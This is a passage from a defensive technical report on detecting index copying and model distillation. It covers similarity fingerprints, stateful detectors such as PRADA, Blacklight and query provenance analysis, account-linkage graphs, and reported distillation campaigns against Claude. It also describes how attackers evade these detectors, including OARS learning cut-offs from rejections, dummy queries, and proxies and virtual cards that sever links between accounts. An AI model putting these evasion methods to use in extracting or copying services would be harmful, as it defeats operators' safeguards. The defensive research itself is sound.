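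SimHash is more compact. It turns each sequence into 64 random-looking bits, then sets each bit of the query's fingerprint to 1 if most of the sequences have a 1 in that position. Similar texts produce fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. This works well for long documents, where a small edit changes only a small share of the sequences. An eight-word query has only six sequences, so changing one affects more of the fingerprint, and the two warranty questions would differ in around ten of the 64 bits. A cut-off of three or four bits, which is reasonable for web pages, would miss them.

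Word-based fingerprints compare the wording of two queries, whereas the cosine similarity of their embeddings compares meaning. An embedding model should place "warranty period" close to "how long is the guarantee", and a multilingual model should do the same for a translation. However, it may also place texts close together when a small difference between them matters a great deal. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of asking how to pause a subscription and how to cancel one, two questions that score as highly similar but need different answers. Product codes are probably worse, since a general-purpose embedding model doesn't capture what many of them refer to.

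Embeddings also take the most computation to search. Xin and Abouelseoud took 56 seconds to compare 20,000 queries with one another using embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The work grows with the square of the number of queries, so on the same hardware the invented service's million daily queries would take about 39 hours. Approximate methods avoid most of these comparisons. Xin and Abouelseoud used HNSW, which links each embedding to some of its neighbours and searches by moving from neighbour to neighbour. It processed about 210,000 queries in minutes. It occasionally misses a neighbour, but this hardly affects a detector that counts hundreds of them.

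| Measure | What it finds | What it misses or confuses | Storage per million queries, without lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match after normalising | Retries and copied queries | Any change of wording | 8 MB |
| Jaccard similarity through MinHash | Templates with one part changed | Paraphrases, and changes in the middle of a short query | 512 MB |
| SimHash | Small edits to long queries | Most edits to short queries | 8 MB |
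| Cosine similarity of embeddings | Paraphrases and, with some models, translations | Confuses questions that differ in one important word | 3 GB |

MinHash seems the best starting point for detecting templates, with embeddings for campaigns that paraphrase. A 30-day window in the invented service would hold 30 million queries, which would take about 15 gigabytes as MinHash signatures and 90 gigabytes as embeddings. Both are practical to store for a service of that size.

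### Similar queries and different passages

The two warranty questions share most of their words, but if each product has its own manual, they may retrieve no passages in common. Two customers can also describe the same fault in different words and receive the same ten passages. Query similarity is therefore distinct from result overlap, and the operator of an index can measure both.

| | Results overlap heavily | Results overlap little |
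|---|---|---|
| **Queries are similar** | Retries: someone repeats or slightly rewords a question | Template sweeps: a program asks the same question about one product after another |
| **Queries are different** | Many people ask about the same thing in their own words | Broad exploration: a researcher, or a copier who varies the questions |

This table comes from reasoning about how search works, not from measurements of real traffic. The placement of entries in the table also depends on the similarity measure. Using embeddings would move many customers with the same fault from the bottom left to the top left, because their queries mean the same thing.

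An exact repeat returns the same passages until the index changes, so a copier who wants to finish has to stay in the right-hand column, where queries recover new passages. Qi and colleagues' strings of random words drifted to the left and wasted queries. A detector that uses similarity alone would catch the template sweeps at the top right, but it would miss a campaign at the bottom right, where the copier varies the questions as RAGCrawler does. It would also raise alarms about people who are only retrying a search.

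Passage identifiers help identify false alarms. Once the detector has found a cluster of similar queries, the operator can check how many new passages each query retrieved. A cluster of 4,000 retries and reworded questions might retrieve a few dozen distinct passages in total, while a sweep of 4,000 products could retrieve up to 40,000. The check doesn't help against a careful copier, whose queries don't form a cluster.

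### Detectors built for other attacks

Researchers developed stateful detection mainly to protect image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" or "stop sign" to a picture. The results below are for those classifiers unless stated otherwise. None are for retrieval indexes or the distillation of language models, although copying a classifier is closely related to distillation.

An attacker can copy a classifier by sending it images, recording the labels and training a substitute on them. Early attacks started from a few natural images and generated thousands of artificial variations. In *PRADA*, Juuti and colleagues (2018) expected the distances between such queries to look unnatural. For each new image from a client, their detector finds the distance to the closest earlier image with the same label. In ordinary use, these distances should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell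 curve). After 100 queries, the detector starts applying the Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the distances fit that curve, and it raises an alarm if the score falls below a set threshold.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. It needed 5,560 queries to detect another attack, which sends ordinary-looking random samples for its first 5,000. On a road sign classifier, PRADA missed one of four attacks completely at the thresholds that produced few or no false alarms on every kind of harmless traffic. A stricter threshold caught it but raised many false alarms on photographs taken from a car approaching a sign. Those images are close to one another and far from the images of the next sign, so their distances do not form a bell curve either.

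PRADA examines one client at a time, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can avoid it. They also estimate that an attacker with one account could hide by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries. *D-ADD* (2025) shows a weakness more relevant to retrieval. It tests PRADA against KnockoffNets, an attack that copies a classifier by sending it ordinary images from an unrelated collection. PRADA barely responds, because the attacker does not manipulate the distances between queries. Someone who copies an index by sending ordinary-sounding questions would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

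**Nearest neighbours within an account.** *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) addresses a different threat, the search for adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier can find one by sending thousands of slightly altered versions of an image and observing the labels it returns.

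Their detector converts each image into an embedding of 256 numbers and calculates its mean distance to the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account. If the mean falls below a cut-off, the service bans the account and clears its history. The researchers set the cut-off so that it would flag 0.1% of a large set of ordinary images sent in random order. They chose 50 neighbours because increasing the number up to 50 allowed a stricter cut-off, but increasing it further made little difference.

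One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 288 alarms. Another needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. Both averaged one alarm every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm. The attacker would have to open a new account after each alarm. When Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to disguise the similarity between queries, the best version of the attack still set off 97 alarms.

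They criticise PRADA for comparing raw pixels, which shifting or brightening an image changes a great deal. But their own detector also relies on accounts being expensive. In the hypothetical campaign, each account sends four queries a day, so a 100-hour history, one of the lengths they consider, would hold about 17 queries. The detector could not find 50 neighbours among them, so it would raise no alarm.

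The natural remedy is to compare queries from all accounts, but this requires a much faster method of comparison. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that comparing one image directly with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Its detector instead rounds the pixel values, slides a short window along the rows of pixels and hashes the contents at every position. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags any new image that shares more than 25 with an earlier one. The sliding window plays the same role for images as three-word sequences do for text, and the researchers trace the method to software for finding plagiarism and spam.

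A table of hashes makes the lookup time almost independent of the number of stored queries. A million fingerprints take about 2 gigabytes. In tests on four image collections, Blacklight detected every run of the five attacks tested, usually within seven queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The detector from Chen and colleagues flagged under 2% of the attack queries, largely because it clears its history after each alarm. Between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded against this detector if the attacker continued from new accounts.

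Blacklight's results depend on attackers sending similar queries. Someone looking for an adversarial example has to do so because each query must stay close to one original image, but someone copying an index gains by making each query different from the last. Blacklight's detection rate is therefore evidence that shared fingerprints find near-duplicates quickly across accounts, but it does not indicate how many index copiers would send near-duplicates.

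Blacklight was less secure than the first tests suggested, even against the attacks it was built for. An attack called OARS uses the detector's rejections to learn how different its queries have to be. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OARS succeeded in 77.63% of attempts on average. Immediate rejection reveals the cut-off to attackers, which is another reason to act on accounts after a delay.

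**Query provenance analysis** is a family of methods that Yao and colleagues considered promising against RAGCrawler. The detector from Li, Zhang and colleagues links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a minimum based on ordinary traffic. Over time, the links form separate graphs, and each graph's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A sum works better than an average here because an attacker can keep each similarity low but still has to send many related queries, which all add to the total.

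A statistical test picks out graphs with unusually high scores. A neural network trained on examples of attacks and ordinary traffic then examines the shape of each graph with more than 15 queries. The researchers say that an attack on an image produces repeated bursts of variations around a point that gradually moves, while ordinary queries form small, irregular groups. In traffic where 1% of queries came from attacks, the detector on average caught 96% of attack queries with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, while Blacklight needed five. It reduced the success rate of OARS to 4.08%.

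The false-positive rate rose to 5.29% without the neural network and to 1.31% without the minimum similarity for links. The detector was weakest against two attacks on small images, which still succeeded in 18% and 20% of attempts because some attempts finished within ten queries.

Judging a whole sequence suits index copying better than judging pairs, since a copier, like someone attacking an image model, has to send many related queries. But the network learned what attacks on images look like. A template sweep would probably form one dense group of queries that doesn't move in any direction, and a campaign that follows gaps in the copier's knowledge might form long chains of loosely related topics. An operator would need examples of both, and of its own ordinary traffic, to train an equivalent network. This report later covers evidence from language models on other tests that examine whole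 windows or groups of accounts.

**False alarms on similar inputs.** Researchers usually simulate ordinary traffic with photo collections that contain few near-duplicates, which makes similarity detectors look better than they are. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested frames from online videos of faces. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames, and query provenance analysis wrongly flagged 0.23%.

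*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) found a similar problem. The researchers built sequences of 50 images and counted how many of them each detector flagged. They ran Blacklight with its recommended settings and again with settings they had tuned for accuracy. Each cell gives the result for small images (CIFAR-10), followed by the result for larger ones (ImageNet).

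| Sequences flagged, out of 100 | Blacklight, recommended settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Copies of one image with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive stills from a security camera | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With the recommended settings, Blacklight flagged 63% to 66% of the harmless sequences. Tuning removed the false alarms but also made Blacklight miss about half of the attacks. No similarity setting worked well, because stills from a camera are as similar to each other as the images in an attack.

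Lee and colleagues solved this with a detector that first collects similar queries, then looks at how the classifier's confidence changes from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each image in response to the last answer, so the confidence follows a trend, whereas with camera stills it should vary at random. The closest equivalent for an index is the check on new passages described above, which also uses the answers to separate harmless repetition from a search for something new. Lee and colleagues also dismiss detection within single accounts, like that of Chen and colleagues, because an attacker can easily avoid it by using several accounts. They evaded Blacklight with a small modification to an existing attack, but did not test query provenance analysis.

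These detectors do not transfer easily from images to other data. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested several of them on attacks against malware classifiers and found them much less effective. Malware has to keep working, so an attacker has to swap whole components rather than change every value slightly, as they could with pixels. Text is also made of separate pieces, and changing one word can completely change a question. Rashid and Such had more success combining similarity with several other signals.

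### Where to put the cut-off

Every method that counts near-duplicates needs a rule for identifying them. With embeddings, the simplest rule is a fixed cosine similarity threshold for all queries. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for images. When its detector finds a match in its shared store, it can return the stored answer to the earlier query, so the attacker learns nothing new.

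Semantic caches also compare queries by similarity. To save money, they reuse a language model's stored answer when a new query is similar enough to an old one. A bad match gives the user a wrong answer, and researchers can count these errors, so caches provide the best available evidence on fixed similarity cut-offs for text.

*GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) compared similarity cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.9 and settled on 0.8 for all queries. At that cut-off, the cache answered up to 68.8% of queries, and more than 97% of its matches were correct. Later tests on larger and more varied traffic were less favourable. With a loose fixed cut-off, Xin and Abouelseoud found wrong answers on 11% to 34% of all requests, depending on the collection. They also had people check the matches and concluded that these absolute rates are overestimates, because the collections' labels are unreliable for very similar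 queries.

vCache, a system that Schroeder and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the fixed cut-off with a separate one for each stored query. The reason, as *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) summarises it, is that correct and incorrect matches have heavily overlapping similarities and the best cut-off varies widely from query to query. A single value then either allows too many errors or becomes so strict that the cache accepts little beyond exact repeats.

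Xin and Abouelseoud reproduced vCache's rule for reusing stored answers from its code. Each stored query keeps a history of how similar later queries were to it and whether its answer would have been right for them. The system always generates a new answer until this history has six entries, two of which are artificial starting values. After that, it fits a curve to the history to estimate the similarity at which matches become reliable and how uncertain that estimate is. It then reuses the stored answer with a probability that keeps the expected error rate below a chosen target. Each time it generates a new answer instead, it adds to the history.

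This caution limits how often the cache can reuse an answer. When *Many Steps into One* (2026) removed the allowance for uncertainty from a version of vCache, the share of queries answered from the cache rose to about 85%, but the answers became less accurate than the model's own answers without a cache.

The evidence against a single cut-off is therefore strong for caches, and it applies to enumeration with one important change. A cache makes an error when it matches two similar questions that need different answers. A detector may need to find such pairs, because two similar questions about different products could belong to a template sweep. Copying vCache's rule directly would train the detector to ignore the sweep. The operator could still use the same technique to estimate, for each region of the index, the similarity above which queries usually retrieve the same passages, and then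 treat pairs above that level that share few passages as a separate category.

A compromise that takes less computation uses two cut-offs and checks the pairs between them more closely. In Xin and Abouelseoud's version, the cache accepts any match above 0.97, rejects any below a lower limit, and has a second model compare the query with the stored answer for anything in between. Without further training, the second model helped only slightly on one collection and made results worse on another. After training on examples from each collection, it beat the fixed cut-off at all 18 settings they compared. But on several years of customer-support messages, the traffic changed so much that the training became harmful. A detector that works from logs can use a slow second check because no user is waiting for it, but the operator would have to keep retraining the model.

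Whatever the rule, a similarity cut-off chosen for one embedding model does not carry over to another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compared two models on the same three collections of queries. Random pairs of queries had an average cosine similarity of about 0 under the first model and between 0.69 and 0.76 under the second. A cut-off of 0.55 was usable with the first model but would have matched essentially every pair with the second. For the second model, the study therefore used 0.85, which held the same rank among that model's similarities as 0.55 did among the first model's. An operator who changes the embedding model has to repeat this calibration, and even then an equal rank does not guarantee that the matched queries are equally alike in meaning.

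The number of chance matches also depends on the size of the store. Suppose only one in a million random pairs of legitimate queries exceeds the similarity cut-off. A new query from an account with 300 earlier queries would almost never match that history by chance. In a shared store of 30 million queries, the average query would have 30 chance neighbours, and a query on a popular subject would have many more. The detector should therefore compare each query's neighbour count with the number that ordinary traffic on the same subject produces, instead of treating any near-duplicate from another account as suspicious.

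## Linking accounts through metadata and timing

A copier who varies the questions across many accounts leaves few near-duplicate queries, but still has to register each account, pay for it if the service charges, and connect to it from somewhere. These steps leave traces that do not depend on what the accounts ask. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) presents a system that can identify accounts run by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) even if the accounts never post anything malicious. It was tested on a webmail service and four social networks.

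The evidence in this section comes from social networks, a search engine's logs, a website's defence against crawlers, and companies watching for distillation. None of it comes from a case of someone copying a retrieval index.

### Accounts as a graph

An operator can represent links between accounts as a graph. Each account is a point, or node, and a line, or edge, joins two accounts that share an attribute, such as a payment card, a network address or a device. Sign-up patterns can also link accounts, for example when someone registers a batch of random-looking email addresses within minutes. Request metadata, the technical details that software sends with each request, can link them too.

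Some attributes are much more common than others, so the edges need weights. Suppose m of the service's A accounts share a value. If one account has that value, the probability that an unrelated account also has it is about m/A. If accounts with the same owner always shared the value, a match would multiply the odds of common ownership by about A/m.

The 100,000 accounts in the hypothetical service form about 5 billion pairs. If one campaign runs 1,000 of the accounts, about 500,000 pairs have the same owner, so the odds that a random pair shares an owner are about 1 to 10,000. The table shows how three kinds of match change those odds.

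| Shared attribute | Accounts that share it | Pairs it links | Odds multiplied by | Chance that a linked pair has one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 2 | 1 | 50,000 | 83% |
| Unusual device configuration | 40 | 780 | 2,500 | 20% |
| Office network address | 5,000 | 12.5 million | 20 | 0.2% |

The office address produces 12.5 million edges, but they provide almost no information. An operator that weighted every edge equally would mistake 5,000 colleagues for the largest campaign on the service. A later section covers this kind of false alarm.

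The 83% figure for the card is too high, because the formula assumes that unrelated accounts share a value only by accident, but couples and small firms share cards on purpose. An operator that has investigated enough past cases could replace m/A with the rate at which honest accounts share cards.

Weaker attributes can be combined. If two accounts share both the office address and the device configuration, their odds are multiplied by 20 × 2,500 = 50,000, the same factor as for the card. This works only if the two attributes are independent. If the company gives all its staff the same laptop, accounts from its office are likely to share a device configuration anyway, so the second match adds almost nothing.

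A large campaign can also make its own metadata look less rare. If all 1,000 accounts run the same script and send the same unusual metadata value, A/m is only 100, even though no honest account sends that value. As with rare passages, the operator should measure how common a value is in earlier traffic or among accounts it already trusts.

Once the edges have weights, the operator drops those below a cut-off and looks for groups. The simplest kind of group is a connected component, in which a path of edges leads from any account to any other. Suppose the campaign uses 250 cards, with four accounts on each. Linking accounts by card alone would produce 250 groups of four, each of which could be a family. A few rare devices or addresses that appear in several groups would join those groups into a much larger one.

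A single wrong edge can join an honest group to a campaign, just as chains of similar queries can merge unrelated clusters. Density, the share of possible pairs that are joined by an edge, helps identify these cases. Forty accounts have 780 possible pairs. If edges join 700 of them, the density is about 90%, and one wrong edge makes little difference. If the forty accounts form a chain, they have 39 edges and a density of 5%, and removing any edge splits the group.

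### Accounts that act in step

A copier can give each account its own card and address but still run all of them from one program, which may make the accounts act at the same times. Facebook built two systems to find such accounts.

In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) looked for fake Likes on Facebook Pages. They argue that it is hard to obtain many accounts, so people who sell Likes have to reuse the same ones for many customers. CopyCatch flags any group of at least n accounts that Liked the same m Pages, if the Likes for each Page fell within a set time window. Each Page has its own window, so waiting between Pages doesn't help the accounts avoid detection. A looser version also flags accounts that match the group on most of the Pages.

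Searching for every such group exactly would take far too long. CopyCatch instead starts from randomly chosen Likes, finds the accounts that Liked the same Page at about the same time, and checks which other Pages those accounts have in common. It then adjusts the time windows and the set of Pages, and repeats. The researchers ran it on up to 10.4 billion Likes.

The researchers call the effect "multi-user rate limiting" because it restricts what a group can do together. Facebook keeps the real figures secret, but with illustrative values of 20 accounts, 5 Pages and a one-week window, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on four Pages, but each further Page can receive only 19 Likes within a week. If the attacker has 100 Pages to promote, their formula allows 5,824 Likes at once instead of 100,000.

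CopyCatch assumes that an account performs each action once. SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, also handles actions that accounts repeat, such as logging in. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or a network address, and happen within a matching window, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the Jaccard measure from the previous section, applied to a week of their actions.

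For example, suppose one account logs in from an address at 9:00, 11:00, 15:00 and 20:00, and another logs in from the same address at 9:20, 11:40, 15:10 and 22:30. Three of the logins match. Counting each match once leaves five distinct actions, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. SynchroTrap keeps the pairs whose similarity is above a cut-off and treats each connected component as a group. It then discards groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because Facebook's security team found that almost all the accounts in larger groups were malicious.

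In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts in each of the five kinds of activity it monitored. Where Facebook already had other detectors, those detectors had missed at least 70% of these accounts. The precision is high, but it does not measure how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed, and the threshold of 200 excludes small ones by design.

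This method suits Page Likes because a Page benefits only if many accounts Like it, so a campaign's accounts have to Like the same Pages. But someone copying an index needs each passage only once and can divide the passages among accounts. Looking for accounts that retrieve the same passages at the same time would therefore mostly find people following the news.

The network address, SynchroTrap's other kind of object, suits an index better because it reflects the attacker's limited resources rather than the target. Facebook used the address as the object for logins and photo uploads. At login alone, SynchroTrap found 321 campaigns with 564,000 accounts, and staff confirmed every account they sampled. A copier who runs a thousand accounts from a few dozen machines would probably leave the same pattern, but one who gives each account its own address would not.

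Timing is also easier to randomise than either paper suggests. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can use one address without any two of them matching too often. But for a week divided into one-hour windows, that limit is about 10^49 accounts, so it gives no practical protection. They rely more on economics, because rented machines cost money by the hour and customers set deadlines, but someone copying an index for their own use may have no deadline.

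*Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) reports that some sellers of Likes evaded methods that group accounts by the Pages they Like in common. The sellers avoided synchronized activity and also Liked seemingly random Pages.

### Search bots and distributed crawlers

*SBotMiner* (Yu, Xie and Ke, 2010) looks in a search engine's query logs for bots that each send too few queries to stand out. It groups users by the queries they share, then checks for bot activity in each group instead of each user. In sampled data from two different months, it attributed over 123 million page views to bots, or 3.8% of the traffic.

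The researchers suspect that much of this traffic came from people preparing phishing attacks or looking for websites with known weaknesses. Such bots have reason to repeat the same searches, while someone copying an index has reason to avoid repeating them. A system that depends on shared queries would therefore be weaker against enumeration than one would expect from the 123 million figure.

*PUBCRAWL* (Jacob, Kirda and colleagues, 2012) studied crawlers that collected public profiles from a large social network. Collecting every profile on a site is much like enumerating an index, except that a crawler requests pages by URL instead of searching for them. The visitors had not logged in, so the researchers treated each IP address as a separate source.

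PubCrawl counts each source's requests in half-hour intervals and divides by the source's total, so that a busy source and a quiet one can show the same traffic pattern. A first set of tests separates crawlers, which tend to keep a steady pace, from people, whose traffic rises and falls with the time of day. PubCrawl then compares each crawler's series, interval by interval, with a representative of every existing cluster. The crawler joins the closest cluster if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. The method doesn't adjust for time shifts, because the researchers wanted to find sources that act at the same moment.

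PubCrawl was tested on about 62 million requests that 763 addresses sent over five days. Its clusters kept different crawlers apart with a precision of 92.84% and kept the sources of one crawler together with a recall of 80.63%. One cluster contained 73 addresses that posed as an ordinary web browser and sent about 350,000 requests a day. PubCrawl also found a crawler that kept changing its addresses, but split it into nine clusters.

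The researchers formed the reference groups behind these percentages partly by judging which series looked alike. They also used the software each source claimed to be running and its part of the network, but the percentages still partly measure PubCrawl's agreement with its own criterion. Low request volume is a more serious obstacle for an index. The researchers excluded sources with fewer than 1,000 requests a day because shorter series gave unreliable statistics, and each account in the invented campaign sends about four a day.

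Accounts that run on exactly the same schedule can be detected even if each sends only four queries a day. Suppose every account in the invented service sends its four queries in different half-hours of a ten-hour working day, chosen at random. There are 4,845 ways to choose the half-hours, so about a million of the 5 billion pairs of accounts would match exactly on any one day. Only about 213 pairs would match two days in a row, and probably none would match for three. Real people have habits, so there would be more chance matches, but a thousand accounts that kept the same schedule as each other for a week would stand out. A program that picks random times for each account would evade this check.

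Relays forward real users' requests through accounts they control. Feedfetcher, a Google service, similarly fetches pages in response to users' requests, and PubCrawl classified its individual sources as ordinary users. But Google spreads the requests over many addresses to balance the load, so traffic from those addresses rises and falls together, and PubCrawl grouped 65 of them into four clusters. A relay that balances its load may leave a similar pattern, even though its queries come from real people and their content doesn't reveal the relay, as the next section explains.

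### Distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Distillation campaigns also run through groups of linked accounts. Anthropic, a target of such campaigns, described this in two reports in 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, describes three campaigns against Anthropic's Claude models. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

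Anthropic's evidence closely matches the linkage graph. In the DeepSeek campaign, the accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which Anthropic took as a sign of load balancing. For Moonshot, Anthropic found hundreds of accounts that reached Claude through several routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. It identified the operation from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's public product plans.

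Accounts were also linked by how they reacted to a change. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. An operator could look for a similar reaction after adding a collection to an index, but this would be weak evidence alone because honest users also hurry to try new things.

Anthropic's September report describes larger operations. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, whose system added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. It also reports that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers to them as its own model's. The table compares three of the operations, with averages calculated from Anthropic's figures.

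| Operation, as Anthropic attributes it | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 5.6 |

Sending 860 requests a day would exceed the invented service's daily limit of 150, though it may be normal for a business that runs software on Claude. The relay's 5.6 requests a day is below the invented service's customer average of ten. Yet 300,000 queries that each returned ten random passages would cover about 95% of the invented index. A real attack would cover less because its results would overlap more.

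The fixed prompt is an unusually easy link to find, since exact matching would connect thousands of accounts as soon as someone noticed it. However, a long text sent by thousands of unrelated accounts is not always suspicious, because popular software often adds its own standard prompt.

Anthropic wrote both reports and has an interest in the subject, since it competes with the companies it names and also argues in the February report for US export controls on chips. Neither report includes a false-positive rate or the number of legitimate customers that the same methods flagged, and outsiders cannot check attributions that depend on private logs. The reports are good evidence that campaigns of this size exist and that shared metadata can expose some of them, but they cannot show what share of campaigns linkage finds.

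*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) summarises a Google report of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. The agencies alleged that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

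Khilar notes that the advisory also describes automated failover, in which a campaign switches to another route when it loses access. This agrees with what Anthropic reports about replacement accounts, but it is not necessarily independent confirmation, because the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the companies.

### Borrowed and stolen attributes

An attacker can falsify, buy or borrow every attribute in the graph. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic links to Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Each of these removes an edge between accounts. A residential proxy's IP address looks like any other household's, and a virtual card may have a number that no other account uses. Khilar's study of detection from queries alone assumes that a determined attacker has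 removed all such links.

However, removing every link between accounts takes effort, and one mistake can be enough to connect them. In some of the February cases, the useful clue was metadata that identified a member of staff. Linking even a few accounts also helps, because the operator can then search for others with similar queries.

Stolen credentials cause a different problem because the account belongs to an innocent customer. Its long history and real payment card make it look more legitimate than a new account. Anthropic reports that the proxy services behind distillation campaigns often use keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. Facebook's security team classified a sample of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught promoting rogue apps and found that attackers had taken over 64% of them through malware or deception, while 29% were fake.

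Banning the account in these cases punishes the victim. The operator would do better to cancel the stolen key or reset the password, then let the owner back in. The operator should also separate the thief's queries from the owner's, for instance by key or network address, before calculating coverage. Cao and colleagues took a similar precaution. When SynchroTrap flagged an account, Facebook cancelled only the actions that matched those of every other account in the group, which left most of the real owner's activity alone.

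Shared infrastructure can also make two campaigns look like one. In February, Anthropic described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. In September, it found that some accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case, an account that first appeared to belong to one user was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

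The accounts in a proxy network really are linked, but the links identify the reseller rather than its customers. If an operator measures coverage by adding up everything these accounts have retrieved, the total may come from hundreds of customers with ordinary questions, each holding only a small part of the index, or from a reseller that keeps a copy of every answer. Anthropic reports that some proxy services save exchanges and sell them, so a proxy can assemble a copy of the index even if its users are honest.

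### Bans and attribution

Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop a campaign that can replace them. If the invented campaign needs 1,000 active accounts for 30 days, and the operator bans each account after ten days, the copier needs 3,000 accounts instead of 1,000. But the queries continue at the same rate, and the copier keeps every passage already retrieved. The bans also make the operator's records less useful, because each replacement account starts with a coverage of zero.

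Instead of banning accounts individually, an operator can identify the organisation behind them. Anthropic says it now does this with proxy accounts so that it can act against a whole operation. In the Alibaba case, traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. An operator that treats the two pools separately has to detect the second from scratch. If it has identified the organisation, it can look for the same metadata, timing and prompts in new accounts, and add the passages retrieved by the old accounts to the new total.

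Acting on the whole group at once also reveals less about how the accounts were detected. If accounts disappear one by one, the copier can compare them with the accounts that remain and work out which attribute exposed them. Knowing which organisation is behind the accounts also allows other responses, such as taking legal action, warning other companies, or requiring suspicious accounts to verify their identity, which a later section covers.

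Copying continues during attribution. At 4,000 queries a day, the hypothetical campaign could reach up to about 33% of the index in ten days if its results were random draws. The operator could reduce the loss by quietly lowering the linked accounts' limits while it investigates.

Mistakes can also do more harm, because a wrong edge in the graph could cut off a whole office, while a wrong ban on one account affects one customer. Few operators of a retrieval index have a threat intelligence team or partners who can confirm what they see. For most, a realistic aim would be to recognise that a new group of accounts belongs to the same campaign as an old one, even if they never learn who runs it.

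## Finding coordinated accounts from their queries alone

If an attacker gives every account its own payment card, network address and schedule, the operator has little except the queries to link the accounts. The operator can look for accounts whose questions, taken together, differ from what ordinary users ask. The measurements in this section come from language models, mostly from tests of model copying, not from retrieval indexes.

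### Testing a window of traffic

The simplest test ignores accounts altogether. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, take a window of 1,500 queries, whoever sent them, and measure how far it lies from past legitimate traffic. Their statistic is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel k, a function that equals 1 for two identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If X is a batch of past queries and Y is the window,

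MMD²(X, Y) = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The first mean is the average similarity between two past queries, the second between two queries in the window, and the third between a past query and one in the window. For example, suppose half the past queries are about warranties and half about returns, and the similarity k is 1 for two queries on the same subject and 0 otherwise. If the window has the same mix, all three means are 0.5 and the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If three-quarters of the window is about warranties, the second mean rises to 0.625, the other two stay at 0.5, and the result is 0.125.

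The researchers set the threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of legitimate batches and taking the value that 95% of the pairs stayed below, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. This threshold should flag about 5% of legitimate windows, and it flagged 5.3% when the researchers compared each window with a single past batch. Averaging over 20 past batches removed much of the random variation and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.3%.

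The evaluation used 14 pairings, each combining an attack with a set of legitimate queries. The table gives the share of windows the test flagged, on average and for two of the pairings.

| Attack queries and legitimate queries | Attackers send 5% of the window | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 pairings | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, mixed with similar questions that lack it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
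| Queries derived from Wikipedia text, mixed with yes-or-no questions | 4.0% | 51.3% | 100% |

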